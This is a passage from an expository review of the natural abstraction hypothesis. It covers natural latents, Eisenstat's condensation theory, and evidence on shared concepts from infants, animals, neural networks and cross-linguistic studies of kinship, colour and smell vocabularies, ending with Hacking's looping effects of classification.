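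Chan and colleagues also noted that none of the theorems available in 2023 showed that learning systems tend to acquire natural abstractions, or that these abstractions form a discrete set. The 2025 theorem doesn't fill either gap. It assumes that Alice has a natural latent, and Wentworth and Lorell offer only informal reasons to expect this. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system with limited capacity to pass on information would tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, so it suits a system that cannot rely on any one input. A reviewer of Chan and colleagues' essay argued that the theory needs to address learning directly, including how much data and computation acquiring an abstraction takes.

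One supporting result had to be withdrawn after Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in the proof and a counterexample. The result concerned a weaker form of redundancy, in which neither observable has to determine the latent, but someone who has seen one observable learns nothing more about the latent from the other. Wentworth and Lorell claimed in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) that replacing such a latent with a random draw based on X₁ alone approximately preserves its redundancy.

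Lorell proved a replacement about two months after the original claim, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025). The new result measures errors by how much one sample reveals about which of two distributions it came from. On that measure, each error after resampling is at most five times the sum of the original errors. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood reported that he and Gillen were still trying to prove a related claim, that whenever a latent is natural in the weaker sense, there is another that is almost as good and is a definite function of the observables. The translatability theorem doesn't depend on either result, because its proof doesn't use resampling.

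### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025), which describes how an agent should organise information that it will use to answer questions, leads to a similar conclusion. Demski (2025) explains the theory in *Condensation* using the example of an information desk. Clerks keep their answers in notebooks and tag each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a relevant tag. The less text the clerk has to fetch in total, the better the notebooks are organised.

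Let X₁ be the answer to question 1 and X₂ the answer to question 2, and suppose the shared bit S is copied perfectly. The table gives the number of bits a clerk must fetch under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Question 1 | Question 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| S in a shared notebook, N₁ and N₂ in separate ones | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Each full answer in its own notebook | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Everything in one notebook | 3 | 3 | 3 |

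The shared notebook is the best arrangement for any combination of questions, because the number of bits the agent must read equals the entropy of the answers in every column. Eisenstat calls this *perfect condensation*. Ordinary compression counts only the three bits needed to store everything, so a single notebook would be good enough. Under condensation, the agent does better by separating S from the noise.

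Demski reports Eisenstat's theorem that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same questions approximately correspond. In the exact case, each concept matches its counterpart when taken together with the more general concepts above it. Condensation can therefore compare whole systems of concepts, such as one where a notebook on differential equations serves both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. A natural latent, by contrast, is a single variable with no internal structure.

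Here too, the noisy copy prevents any arrangement from reaching the minimum for every combination of questions. For example, if the shared notebook contains S, the notebook for question 2 must also record whether the copy was flipped, so someone who asks only question 2 has to fetch 0.469 bits more than the answer contains.

Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, asks what agreement remains in such cases. For example, two agents could each summarise a random walk, which moves one step up or down at a time, by recording its position at selected moments, with finer records in between. If they choose different moments, no entry in one record exactly matches an entry in the other, but a few nearby entries in one are enough to estimate any entry in the other fairly well. The agents could then translate each other's concepts, though they would have to combine several of their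 own to express most of them. This seems a more realistic standard for coarse variables than a perfect match. The main example of the stronger kind of agreement is a set of observations that each add up the rolls of different biased dice, and Eisenstat wants less artificial examples.

Demski points out that condensation ignores how much computation is needed, and that its rule for fetching notebooks is hard to justify except by the results it gives. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective and wants an account of what agents have in common that doesn't assume a universally correct way to represent the world. But the theorem still picks out one correct set of concepts whenever a perfect condensation exists, though only for agents who start with the same questions. Demski observes in *Condensation and relevance* (2026) that both theories try to derive extensive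 agreement from agreement about a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

### Evidence from people and animals

Wentworth and Lorell's main evidence that people arrive at the same abstractions is that babies learn words from a handful of examples. There are 2³⁰ (about a billion) ways to sort thirty objects into dogs and everything else. Each labelled example can at best halve the number of possibilities, so a baby with no prior expectations would need to hear all thirty objects labelled. Babies must therefore already find a few groupings much more likely than the rest, and they must share those expectations with the adults who teach them.

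But people also have similar brains and bodies and grow up among other people, so their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of mind. They also agree less than they think. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Louis Marti and colleagues asked people to judge how similar common animals were to one another, and how similar politicians were. They estimated that people hold at least ten to thirty different versions of the meaning of even a common noun, and found that people greatly overestimate how many others share their own. Such differences need not prevent communication, since two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a finch or a whale and still use the word for the same bird.

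Animals provide a harder test. Chan and colleagues cite a summary of neuroscience by Jan Kirchner, which lists nerve cells that respond to lines or edges at particular angles in fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques. The ancestors of flies and vertebrates separated more than 500 million years ago, so a plausible explanation for the similarity is that all these animals need to process images. The arrangement of the cells varies much more. In some mammals, cells that respond to different angles are arranged around a point like the blades of a pinwheel, while other mammals have similar cells without this arrangement. Very different animals can therefore use the same information even if their brains organise it differently.

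Having a concept such as "person" takes much more than detecting an edge. In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to peck when a photograph contained people, and the birds then sorted photographs they had never seen. Pigeons can therefore learn to draw roughly our distinction when rewarded for it, but they may not draw it unprompted, and they may rely only on colours and textures that tend to accompany people.

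### Evidence from neural networks

Researchers can train neural networks in different ways and inspect what each one learns. Chan and colleagues collected early results showing that networks trained to recognise images often develop similar detectors and learn to classify examples in a similar order, but that some features appear in one network and not in another. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Chan and Neel Nanda trained small networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups. Even networks that had the same design and saw the data in the same order learned different representations.

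Two networks can also agree on familiar cases and differ on new ones. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentences that tested whether a copy understood that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", scores ranged from 0% to 66%. The natural latents theorem wouldn't apply to these copies, because they don't make the same predictions about the new sentences.

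Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the best-known claim of convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They gave pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly, did the same for its caption in the language model, and measured the overlap. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, and Huh and colleagues suggested that all such models were approaching a shared representation of reality. But the highest score was about 0.16, which means that fewer than two of the ten matched on average. Chance would give 0.01 with about a thousand pictures, so the models had something in common but still differed greatly.

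Later work supports narrower versions of the claim. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) describes a method for translating between models' embeddings, the lists of numbers they use to represent texts. The method learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text in both. The translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct embeddings, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. This is stronger evidence than an overlap between neighbours because it shows that translation is feasible in practice. However, all the models had learned from human writing.

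In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations have nothing in common. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores for randomly shuffled data. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared. There was still significant agreement between image and text models on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were.

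The remaining agreement has several possible explanations. People chose what to photograph and wrote the captions, so a network trained on either could learn human categories without independently finding them in the world. None of these experiments tests whether the features that networks share are redundant across separate parts of the world, as the redundancy claim requires. A better test would train systems on data with little human selection, such as raw measurements from different instruments, and check whether the variables they share are the ones that can be inferred from each part of the data.

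## What selects the concepts people use

People find words like "humorous" and "accurate" useful and largely agree on how to use them, even though no instrument can measure whether a joke is humorous or a report is accurate, and no conserved physical quantity corresponds to either concept. The concepts people adopt must therefore depend partly on the people themselves, including how they perceive, learn, communicate and live.

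### Concepts without a physical quantity

A reader of Wentworth's argument about chaos objected that it has trouble with concepts such as "surreal" or "incoherent", though it easily covers the fact that a sheet of paper weighs 72 grams and has slightly more ink in one corner. It has even more trouble with "accurate". If a document describes an ancient event that left little other evidence, its accuracy may make no difference to anything a historian could ever observe, yet we understand what it would mean for the document to be accurate.

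A substance in a sealed box may never poison anyone, but we can still call it "poisonous" because the word describes what would happen if someone ate it. The word describes that outcome only coarsely, covering whether the person would survive but not which organ would fail.

Wentworth agreed that chaos in physical systems doesn't explain all human abstractions, but claimed that his more general idea does. The idea is that an abstraction summarises the information that matters "far away", for various notions of "far away". On his account, a tree's height belongs to a person's model of the tree. "Unpredictable" belongs to a model of how well such models match the world, and "unpredictable to other people" also requires a model of what other people think.

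Wentworth's reply is hard to test as it stands. Every useful word carries information about something, so if investigators can choose the notion of distance after seeing the word, no word could count against the claim. A testable version would have to fix the notion of distance first and then make predictions from it, which Wentworth's reply doesn't do. For example, a careless surveyor's errors will be spread all over a map, so a traveller can judge the whole map by checking any dozen places. The theory could then predict that people talk about the accuracy of a whole source where its errors tend to occur together, and judge each statement separately where they don't.

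### The level at which people name things

Psychologists have measured which concepts people use most readily. The same object can be called furniture, a chair or a kitchen chair. Eleanor Rosch, Carolyn Mervis and colleagues found in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976) that people prefer the middle level, which the researchers called *basic*.

Rosch and colleagues gave people 90 seconds to list the attributes of a category. People listed few for furniture, many more for chairs, and only slightly more for kitchen chairs. The same pattern appeared when people described how they move when using an object, and when the researchers compared the objects' outlines. People were also quicker to confirm that a picture showed a chair than that it showed furniture or a kitchen chair. When they could name a picture freely, they nearly always used the basic word, such as "chair".

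Rosch and colleagues also showed children three pictures and asked which two were the same kind of thing. Three-year-olds were right 99% of the time when the matching pictures came from one basic category, such as two cars, but only 55% of the time when they shared only a broader category, such as a car and a train. Jean Mandler and Patricia Bauer pointed out in 1988 that a child who sees two cars and a dog can also solve the problem by separating vehicles from animals, so the result doesn't show that children learn basic categories first.

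What makes a level basic is hard to define. Rosch and colleagues used *cue validity*, the probability that an object belongs to a category given that it has a certain feature. Gregory Murphy pointed out in 1982 that cue validity can never be higher for a narrower category than for a broader one that contains it. Every chair is a piece of furniture, so an object with four legs is at least as likely to be furniture as to be a chair. A later measure, *category utility*, avoids this problem by also measuring how well the category predicts an object's features. Knowing that something is furniture tells us little about its shape, and knowing that it is a kitchen chair adds little to knowing that it is a chair.

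The basic level also depends on what a person knows. Rosch and colleagues' American participants treated "tree" and "fish" as basic, although the researchers had expected "maple" and "trout" to be. In 1991, James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor tested bird experts and dog experts on both kinds of animal. Bird experts identified a robin as a robin as quickly as they identified it as a bird, and they listed about as many new attributes for particular species as for birds in general. With dogs, they showed the usual preference for the basic level. Dog experts showed the reverse pattern. Because each person was tested on both animals, general ability can't explain the difference. Properties cluster in the world, but experience affects which clusters a person notices.

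### Simple and informative vocabularies

According to the *efficient communication* account, languages balance simplicity against informativeness. A single word for all relatives would be easy to learn but wouldn't tell a listener which one the speaker meant, while giving each relative a separate word would avoid that ambiguity but leave people with too many words to learn easily.

Suppose people mention their four grandparents equally often. English divides them by sex into grandmothers and grandfathers. The Abelam language of New Guinea has one word for the mother's parents and another for the father's parents, according to Science News' *Family labels framed similarly across cultures*. A third system could use one word for the mother's father and the father's mother, and another for the other two. All three systems leave the listener with 1 bit of uncertainty about which grandparent is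 meant, but no documented language has a word for either of the third system's categories. A natural explanation is that its definitions are more complicated, since each needs an "or".

As with green and grue, this depends on which terms are basic. In a language with a basic term for "opposite-sex parent", the mother's father and the father's mother would both be a parent's opposite-sex parent. The distinction is plausible, since many languages distinguish the children of a parent's opposite-sex siblings from those of same-sex siblings.

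Kemp and Regier (2012), in *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles*, tested the account on 487 kinship systems and 56 types of relative. They measured a system's complexity by the length of the rules needed to define its words, and its informativeness by how well the words identify relatives, giving more weight to relatives mentioned more often in collections of text. The existing systems achieved a near-optimal balance between simplicity and informativeness.

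According to Levinson's *Kinship and Human Thought* (2012), there are about 10⁵⁵ possible systems for these relatives, and the existing ones are a tiny fraction of them. Most of the others are jumbles that nobody would want to learn, so a harder test would compare existing systems with sensible alternatives.

### A vocabulary for four shades

Colour words can be analysed with the information bottleneck, the trade-off between how much a summary stores and how much it reveals about what matters. Take four shades, A to D, that lie next to one another in that order and come up equally often in conversation. A speaker who looks at one of them is slightly unsure which it is:

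| Speaker looks at | Probability of A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Let M be the speaker's belief (one row of the table), W the word they choose and U the actual shade. The *complexity* of a vocabulary is I(M;W), and its *accuracy* is I(W;U). If one word covers A and B, a listener who hears it assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 to the four shades. The listener's uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1.36, so the accuracy is 0.64 bits.

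| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| A and B / C and D | 1 | 0.64 |
| A and D / B and C | 1 | 0.28 |
| A and C / B and D | 1 | 0.15 |
| Four words | 2 | 0.95 |

The three two-word vocabularies are equally complex. As Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik explain in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), if each meaning always gets the same word, this measure of complexity depends only on how often people use each word. Grouping neighbouring shades is best because people confuse them, so a word for both A and B loses little of what the speaker knew. Accuracy therefore rules out odd groupings of shades, whereas complexity ruled out the odd grouping of grandparents.

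Going from two words to four adds 1 bit of complexity and 0.31 bits of accuracy. This is worthwhile only if β, the most complexity a speaker will accept per bit of accuracy, is above about 3.2.

### Colour names in 110 languages

In the World Color Survey, speakers of 110 unwritten languages, about 24 per language, named 330 coloured chips. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues analysed these data together with English data in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018). They represented a speaker's belief about each chip as a blurred region in a colour space where distances roughly match the differences people see. For each language, they found the β at which its colour words came closest to the theoretical optimum.

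The average language fell short of the optimum by 0.18 bits. The average β was 1.03, so an extra bit of complexity was worthwhile only if it added at least 1/1.03 ≈ 0.97 bits of accuracy. The languages therefore make only distinctions that add nearly as much accuracy as complexity.

Small changes in β also reproduced much of the variation between languages. As β rises, the best vocabulary gains new colour categories one at a time, and each category is weak at first. The theory therefore predicts that speakers of some languages will disagree about what to call certain colours, as they do for blue in several languages. It wrongly predicts that yellow will appear before black, white and red. The languages with the fewest colour words have black, white and red as their main categories, but no dominant yellow.

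Zaslavsky and colleagues tested whether almost any vocabulary would look efficient by shifting each language's categories around the colour circle to make 39 variants. In 93% of languages, the real vocabulary was more efficient than every variant. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applied the same theory to names for household containers and animals, and found that the container names were also near-optimal.

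#### How often people need each colour

These results depend on how often people need to talk about each colour, which Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated from colour names. For each language, they looked for the most even distribution that still made colours easy to guess from their names, then averaged these distributions across languages. This could be circular, because they used the same kind of data to make the estimate and to test the model. They reduced this risk by testing the model on languages they had left out of the estimate, but a bias common to all the languages would remain.

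When they instead assumed that people need every colour equally often, the average shortfall rose only from 0.18 to 0.24 bits, but the mismatch between predicted and actual names rose from 0.18 to 0.39, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no relation. The predicted categories therefore depend much more on the estimate of need than the finding that languages are efficient does.

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that in a 2020 study, estimates based on how often colour words appear in English text worked as well as estimates based on naming data. This makes circularity less of a concern, but the analyses they review all assume that people in every culture have the same needs.

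Need is also hard to separate from perception. Edward Gibson and colleagues argued in 2017 that languages describe warm colours more precisely than cool ones because people more often talk about warm-coloured objects. In response, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*, showed that the structure of colour perception could explain this difference. They still found signs that need has a further effect on colour naming.

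How need should affect a vocabulary depends on how one measures complexity. Suppose 90% of conversations about the four shades concern A or B, divided equally, and the rest are divided equally between C and D. The most accurate two-word vocabulary now gives A its own word, with an accuracy of 0.37 bits compared with 0.29 for the old grouping. If complexity is the number of words, the new vocabulary is better, because both have two words. But complexity in the information bottleneck rises from 0.47 to 0.99 bits, because speakers now use both words often, so the old grouping remains better unless β is above about 6. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik cite a 2025 result that the bottleneck's measure of complexity often doesn't increase when a language adds synonyms, even though people have to learn them.

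#### Would other orderly vocabularies do as well?

Shifting a language's categories around the colour circle keeps their arrangement roughly the same, so it mainly tests their position. Real vocabularies might come close to the optimum simply because their categories are *convex*, meaning that if two colours belong to a category, so does every colour between them. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe several recent studies of this possibility. Koshevoy and Szymanik found in 2025 that more convex vocabularies tend to be closer to the optimum. Imel and Zaslavsky reported in 2026 that neither convexity nor efficiency guarantees the other. In their analysis, efficiency distinguished real colour vocabularies from hypothetical variants better than convexity did, and convexity added little once they had accounted for efficiency.

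This is good evidence that convexity isn't the whole explanation for colour words. The relationship between convexity and efficiency may be different in other domains. Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld found in 2026 that how closely the two are related depends partly on how need is distributed.

Pronouns such as "someone" offer a way to test the trade-off between simplicity and precision outside perception. Denić, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik distinguished six meanings, including a particular person the speaker knows, a particular person the speaker doesn't know, and no particular person. English covers all six with "someone", "anyone" and "no one", whose shortest definitions use four features in total. Russian has seven such pronouns, whose definitions use 16 features. Based on how often each meaning occurs in film subtitles, a listener who always guessed the most common meaning of an English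 pronoun would be right 74% of the time. In Russian, the listener could always be right if speakers chose the most specific pronoun.

Real languages came closer to the optimum for efficient communication than artificial ones that, on average, covered as many meanings and had as much overlap between words. This is a stronger test than comparing kinship systems with random ones. A study of words such as "must" and "may" in 27 languages gave similar results. Efficient communication can therefore help explain words that don't correspond to a physical quantity, although the investigator has to supply the list of meanings.

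### Perception without words

Perception contributes to colour categories before babies learn language. In 2017, Alice Skelton and colleagues repeatedly showed babies aged four to six months one colour, then tested whether they looked longer at a new one. The babies' responses divided colours into roughly red, yellow, green, blue and purple, with boundaries that resembled common ones in the World Color Survey. The babies didn't know any colour words, so neither communication nor learning a language can explain these divisions.

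*Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* describes how Hadza-speaking adults in Tanzania, who share few colour words, named 23 coloured tiles. Their most common answer was "don't know", and they gave the average tile about eight different names. Yet when the tiles were grouped by the name each speaker gave them, 74% of the groups fell within a single colour category common in other languages. That agreement is hard to attribute to a shared vocabulary. The percentage may overstate the agreement, though, because a group of only one tile automatically fits within a category.

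These findings support Quine's view that people start with a sense of similarity. But people with much the same colour vision speak languages with very different numbers of colour words, so perception alone can't determine a vocabulary.

Artificial neural networks can also develop efficient colour words. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks to communicate colours to each other. The resulting vocabularies balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do, but this depended on the networks using discrete symbols instead of continuous signals. Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that efficient colour naming doesn't depend on specific features of human biology. However, the networks received colours as coordinates in a space based on human vision, so human perception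 still affected which colours counted as similar.

### Learning without communication

People might also end up with similar vocabularies because some are easier to learn. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) cites earlier work by Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which neural networks learned convex colour categories more easily.

Researchers can test the effect of learning alone by passing a language along a chain of people, each of whom learns from the previous person's answers. Nobody in the chain has to communicate, so any changes come from learning and memory. When Jing Xu, Mike Dowman and Thomas Griffiths did this with artificial colour words in 2013, the vocabularies became more like those in the World Color Survey. Such vocabularies can therefore develop without pressure to communicate. However, the participants already knew English colour words, which may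 have influenced their answers.

*Simple kinship systems are more learnable* reports three experiments in which people learned artificial kinship terms. They learned simpler systems more easily, and their mistakes tended to make the systems simpler but less informative. If learners repeated such mistakes over many generations, useful distinctions between relatives would disappear unless something else preserved them.

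Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik cite a 2025 study by Smith and Culbertson of a grammatical device that some languages use to mark certain objects of a verb. Communicatively efficient systems arose when people used the language to communicate, but not from learning alone. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) simulated both processes in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*. Each process could produce efficient colour vocabularies by itself, but combining them produced the most human-like ones.

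The results probably differ because simple colour categories are also fairly informative, since similar colours are next to each other. By contrast, a simple kinship system may lump together relatives whom people often need to distinguish, in which case learning and communication favour different vocabularies. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik caution that most explanations of this kind show only how a pattern could arise, not which process produced it.

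### Practical interests

People with the same language and the same kind of eyes can still use different vocabularies. *Semantic Context Matters* (2026) points out that artists, manufacturers and web designers each have their own sets of colour names. Similarly, someone choosing a hard drive cares about its capacity, someone packing it about its size, and someone recycling it about its materials. The maze experiments showed a short-term version of this, in which people represented the obstacles that mattered to their plans.

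Differences in climate provide a test that doesn't depend on professional training. Terry Regier, Alexandra Carstensen and Charles Kemp found in 2016 that languages with a single word for snow and ice tend to be spoken in warmer places. Snow and ice look no more alike in warm places, but people there need to distinguish them less often.

Smell is an even clearer case. English speakers usually struggle to name smells and resort to comparisons, such as "like lemon". In 2014, Asifa Majid and Niclas Burenhult asked speakers of English and of Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers in the Malay Peninsula, to name the same smells and colours. Jahai speakers agreed with each other roughly as much about smells as about colours, whereas English speakers agreed far less about smells than about colours. Jahai has about a dozen words for qualities of smell, including one for a bloody smell that is said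 to attract tigers.

The Jahai differ from English speakers in many ways besides their interests. In 2018, Majid and Nicole Kruspe narrowed the possibilities by comparing two neighbouring peoples who live in the same kind of rainforest and speak closely related languages. The Semaq Beri, who are hunter-gatherers, named smells as easily as colours. The Semelai, who grow crops, found smells harder to name than colours. Environment and language family cannot easily explain this difference, so the most likely cause is their ways of life. But with only two peoples, some other cultural difference could explain it.

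### Shared history

In 1860, the anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan heard a man on a Nebraska reservation call a small boy "uncle". In Omaha kinship systems, one word can cover a mother's brother and that brother's son, who may be much younger than the speaker. Levinson notes that Omaha systems tend to occur where people belong to their father's clan, and the mirror-image Crow systems where people belong to their mother's. Grouping relatives by clan is useful if clans determine whom people can marry or what they inherit, but a general measure of informativeness doesn't account for this.

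Levinson also objects that many of the systems Kemp and Regier studied may descend from the same ancestors. If twenty related languages inherited one efficient system, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. Researchers can address this by reconstructing family trees of languages and counting how often a system arose independently. When Sam Passmore and Fiona Jordan did this for kinship in 2020, they found no universal pattern in how systems of the traditional types change. This suggests that efficiency leaves much of the systems' history unexplained, though it doesn't refute the claim that most of them are efficient.

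Records of one language at different times can show whether a vocabulary stays efficient as it changes. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe a comparison of colour words in Nafaanra, a language spoken in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, recorded 40 years apart. The language had gained colour terms and made finer distinctions, but remained near the theoretical optimum. Inheritance alone wouldn't explain this, since random changes could have moved the vocabulary away from the optimum. But this is only one language, and its speakers may have adopted distinctions from other languages they knew.

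### Categories that change what they describe

Some categories become useful because people act on them. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971. Being 18 or older then predicted who could vote, even though nineteen-year-olds themselves hadn't changed. "Citizen", "married" and "bankrupt" also support reliable predictions because courts, employers and neighbours treat people differently based on them. An observer who knew all about people's bodies but nothing about their laws would have no reason to divide them this way. The natural abstraction hypothesis can accommodate such categories, since any agent that wants to predict a society has a reason to learn them, but it doesn't explain why the society drew the line at 18.

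The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that people can also change because of how others classify them. Pluto's orbit stayed the same when astronomers stopped calling it a planet, but a person who receives a psychiatric diagnosis may come to see themselves differently and change their behaviour. Experts then revise their description of the condition, which can change people's behaviour again. Hacking called this a looping effect in *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995).

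One of Hacking's main examples was multiple personality. Psychiatrists diagnosed it very rarely before 1970 but thousands of times over the next two decades. The number of personalities in a typical patient also grew. He argued that patients learned from therapists, books and television what people with the condition were like, and that their symptoms changed accordingly. He didn't claim they were pretending or that their suffering wasn't real.

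The size of this effect is hard to establish. Diagnoses can also increase because psychiatrists start to recognise cases they used to miss, or because they apply a label more loosely. Isolating Hacking's effect would require showing that the symptoms themselves changed after people learned about the diagnosis, and changed less among similar people who hadn't heard of it.

Muhammad Ali Khalidi objected in 2010 that feedback from classification isn't unique to people. Dog breeders, for example, classify dogs, breed them to fit the classification and then revise their standards as the dogs change. But dogs don't change by learning what breeders call them, so a narrower form of Hacking's point still holds. A forecaster predicting how a psychiatric condition will develop may therefore need to know how doctors define it and how many people have heard of it, as well as how many have its symptoms.
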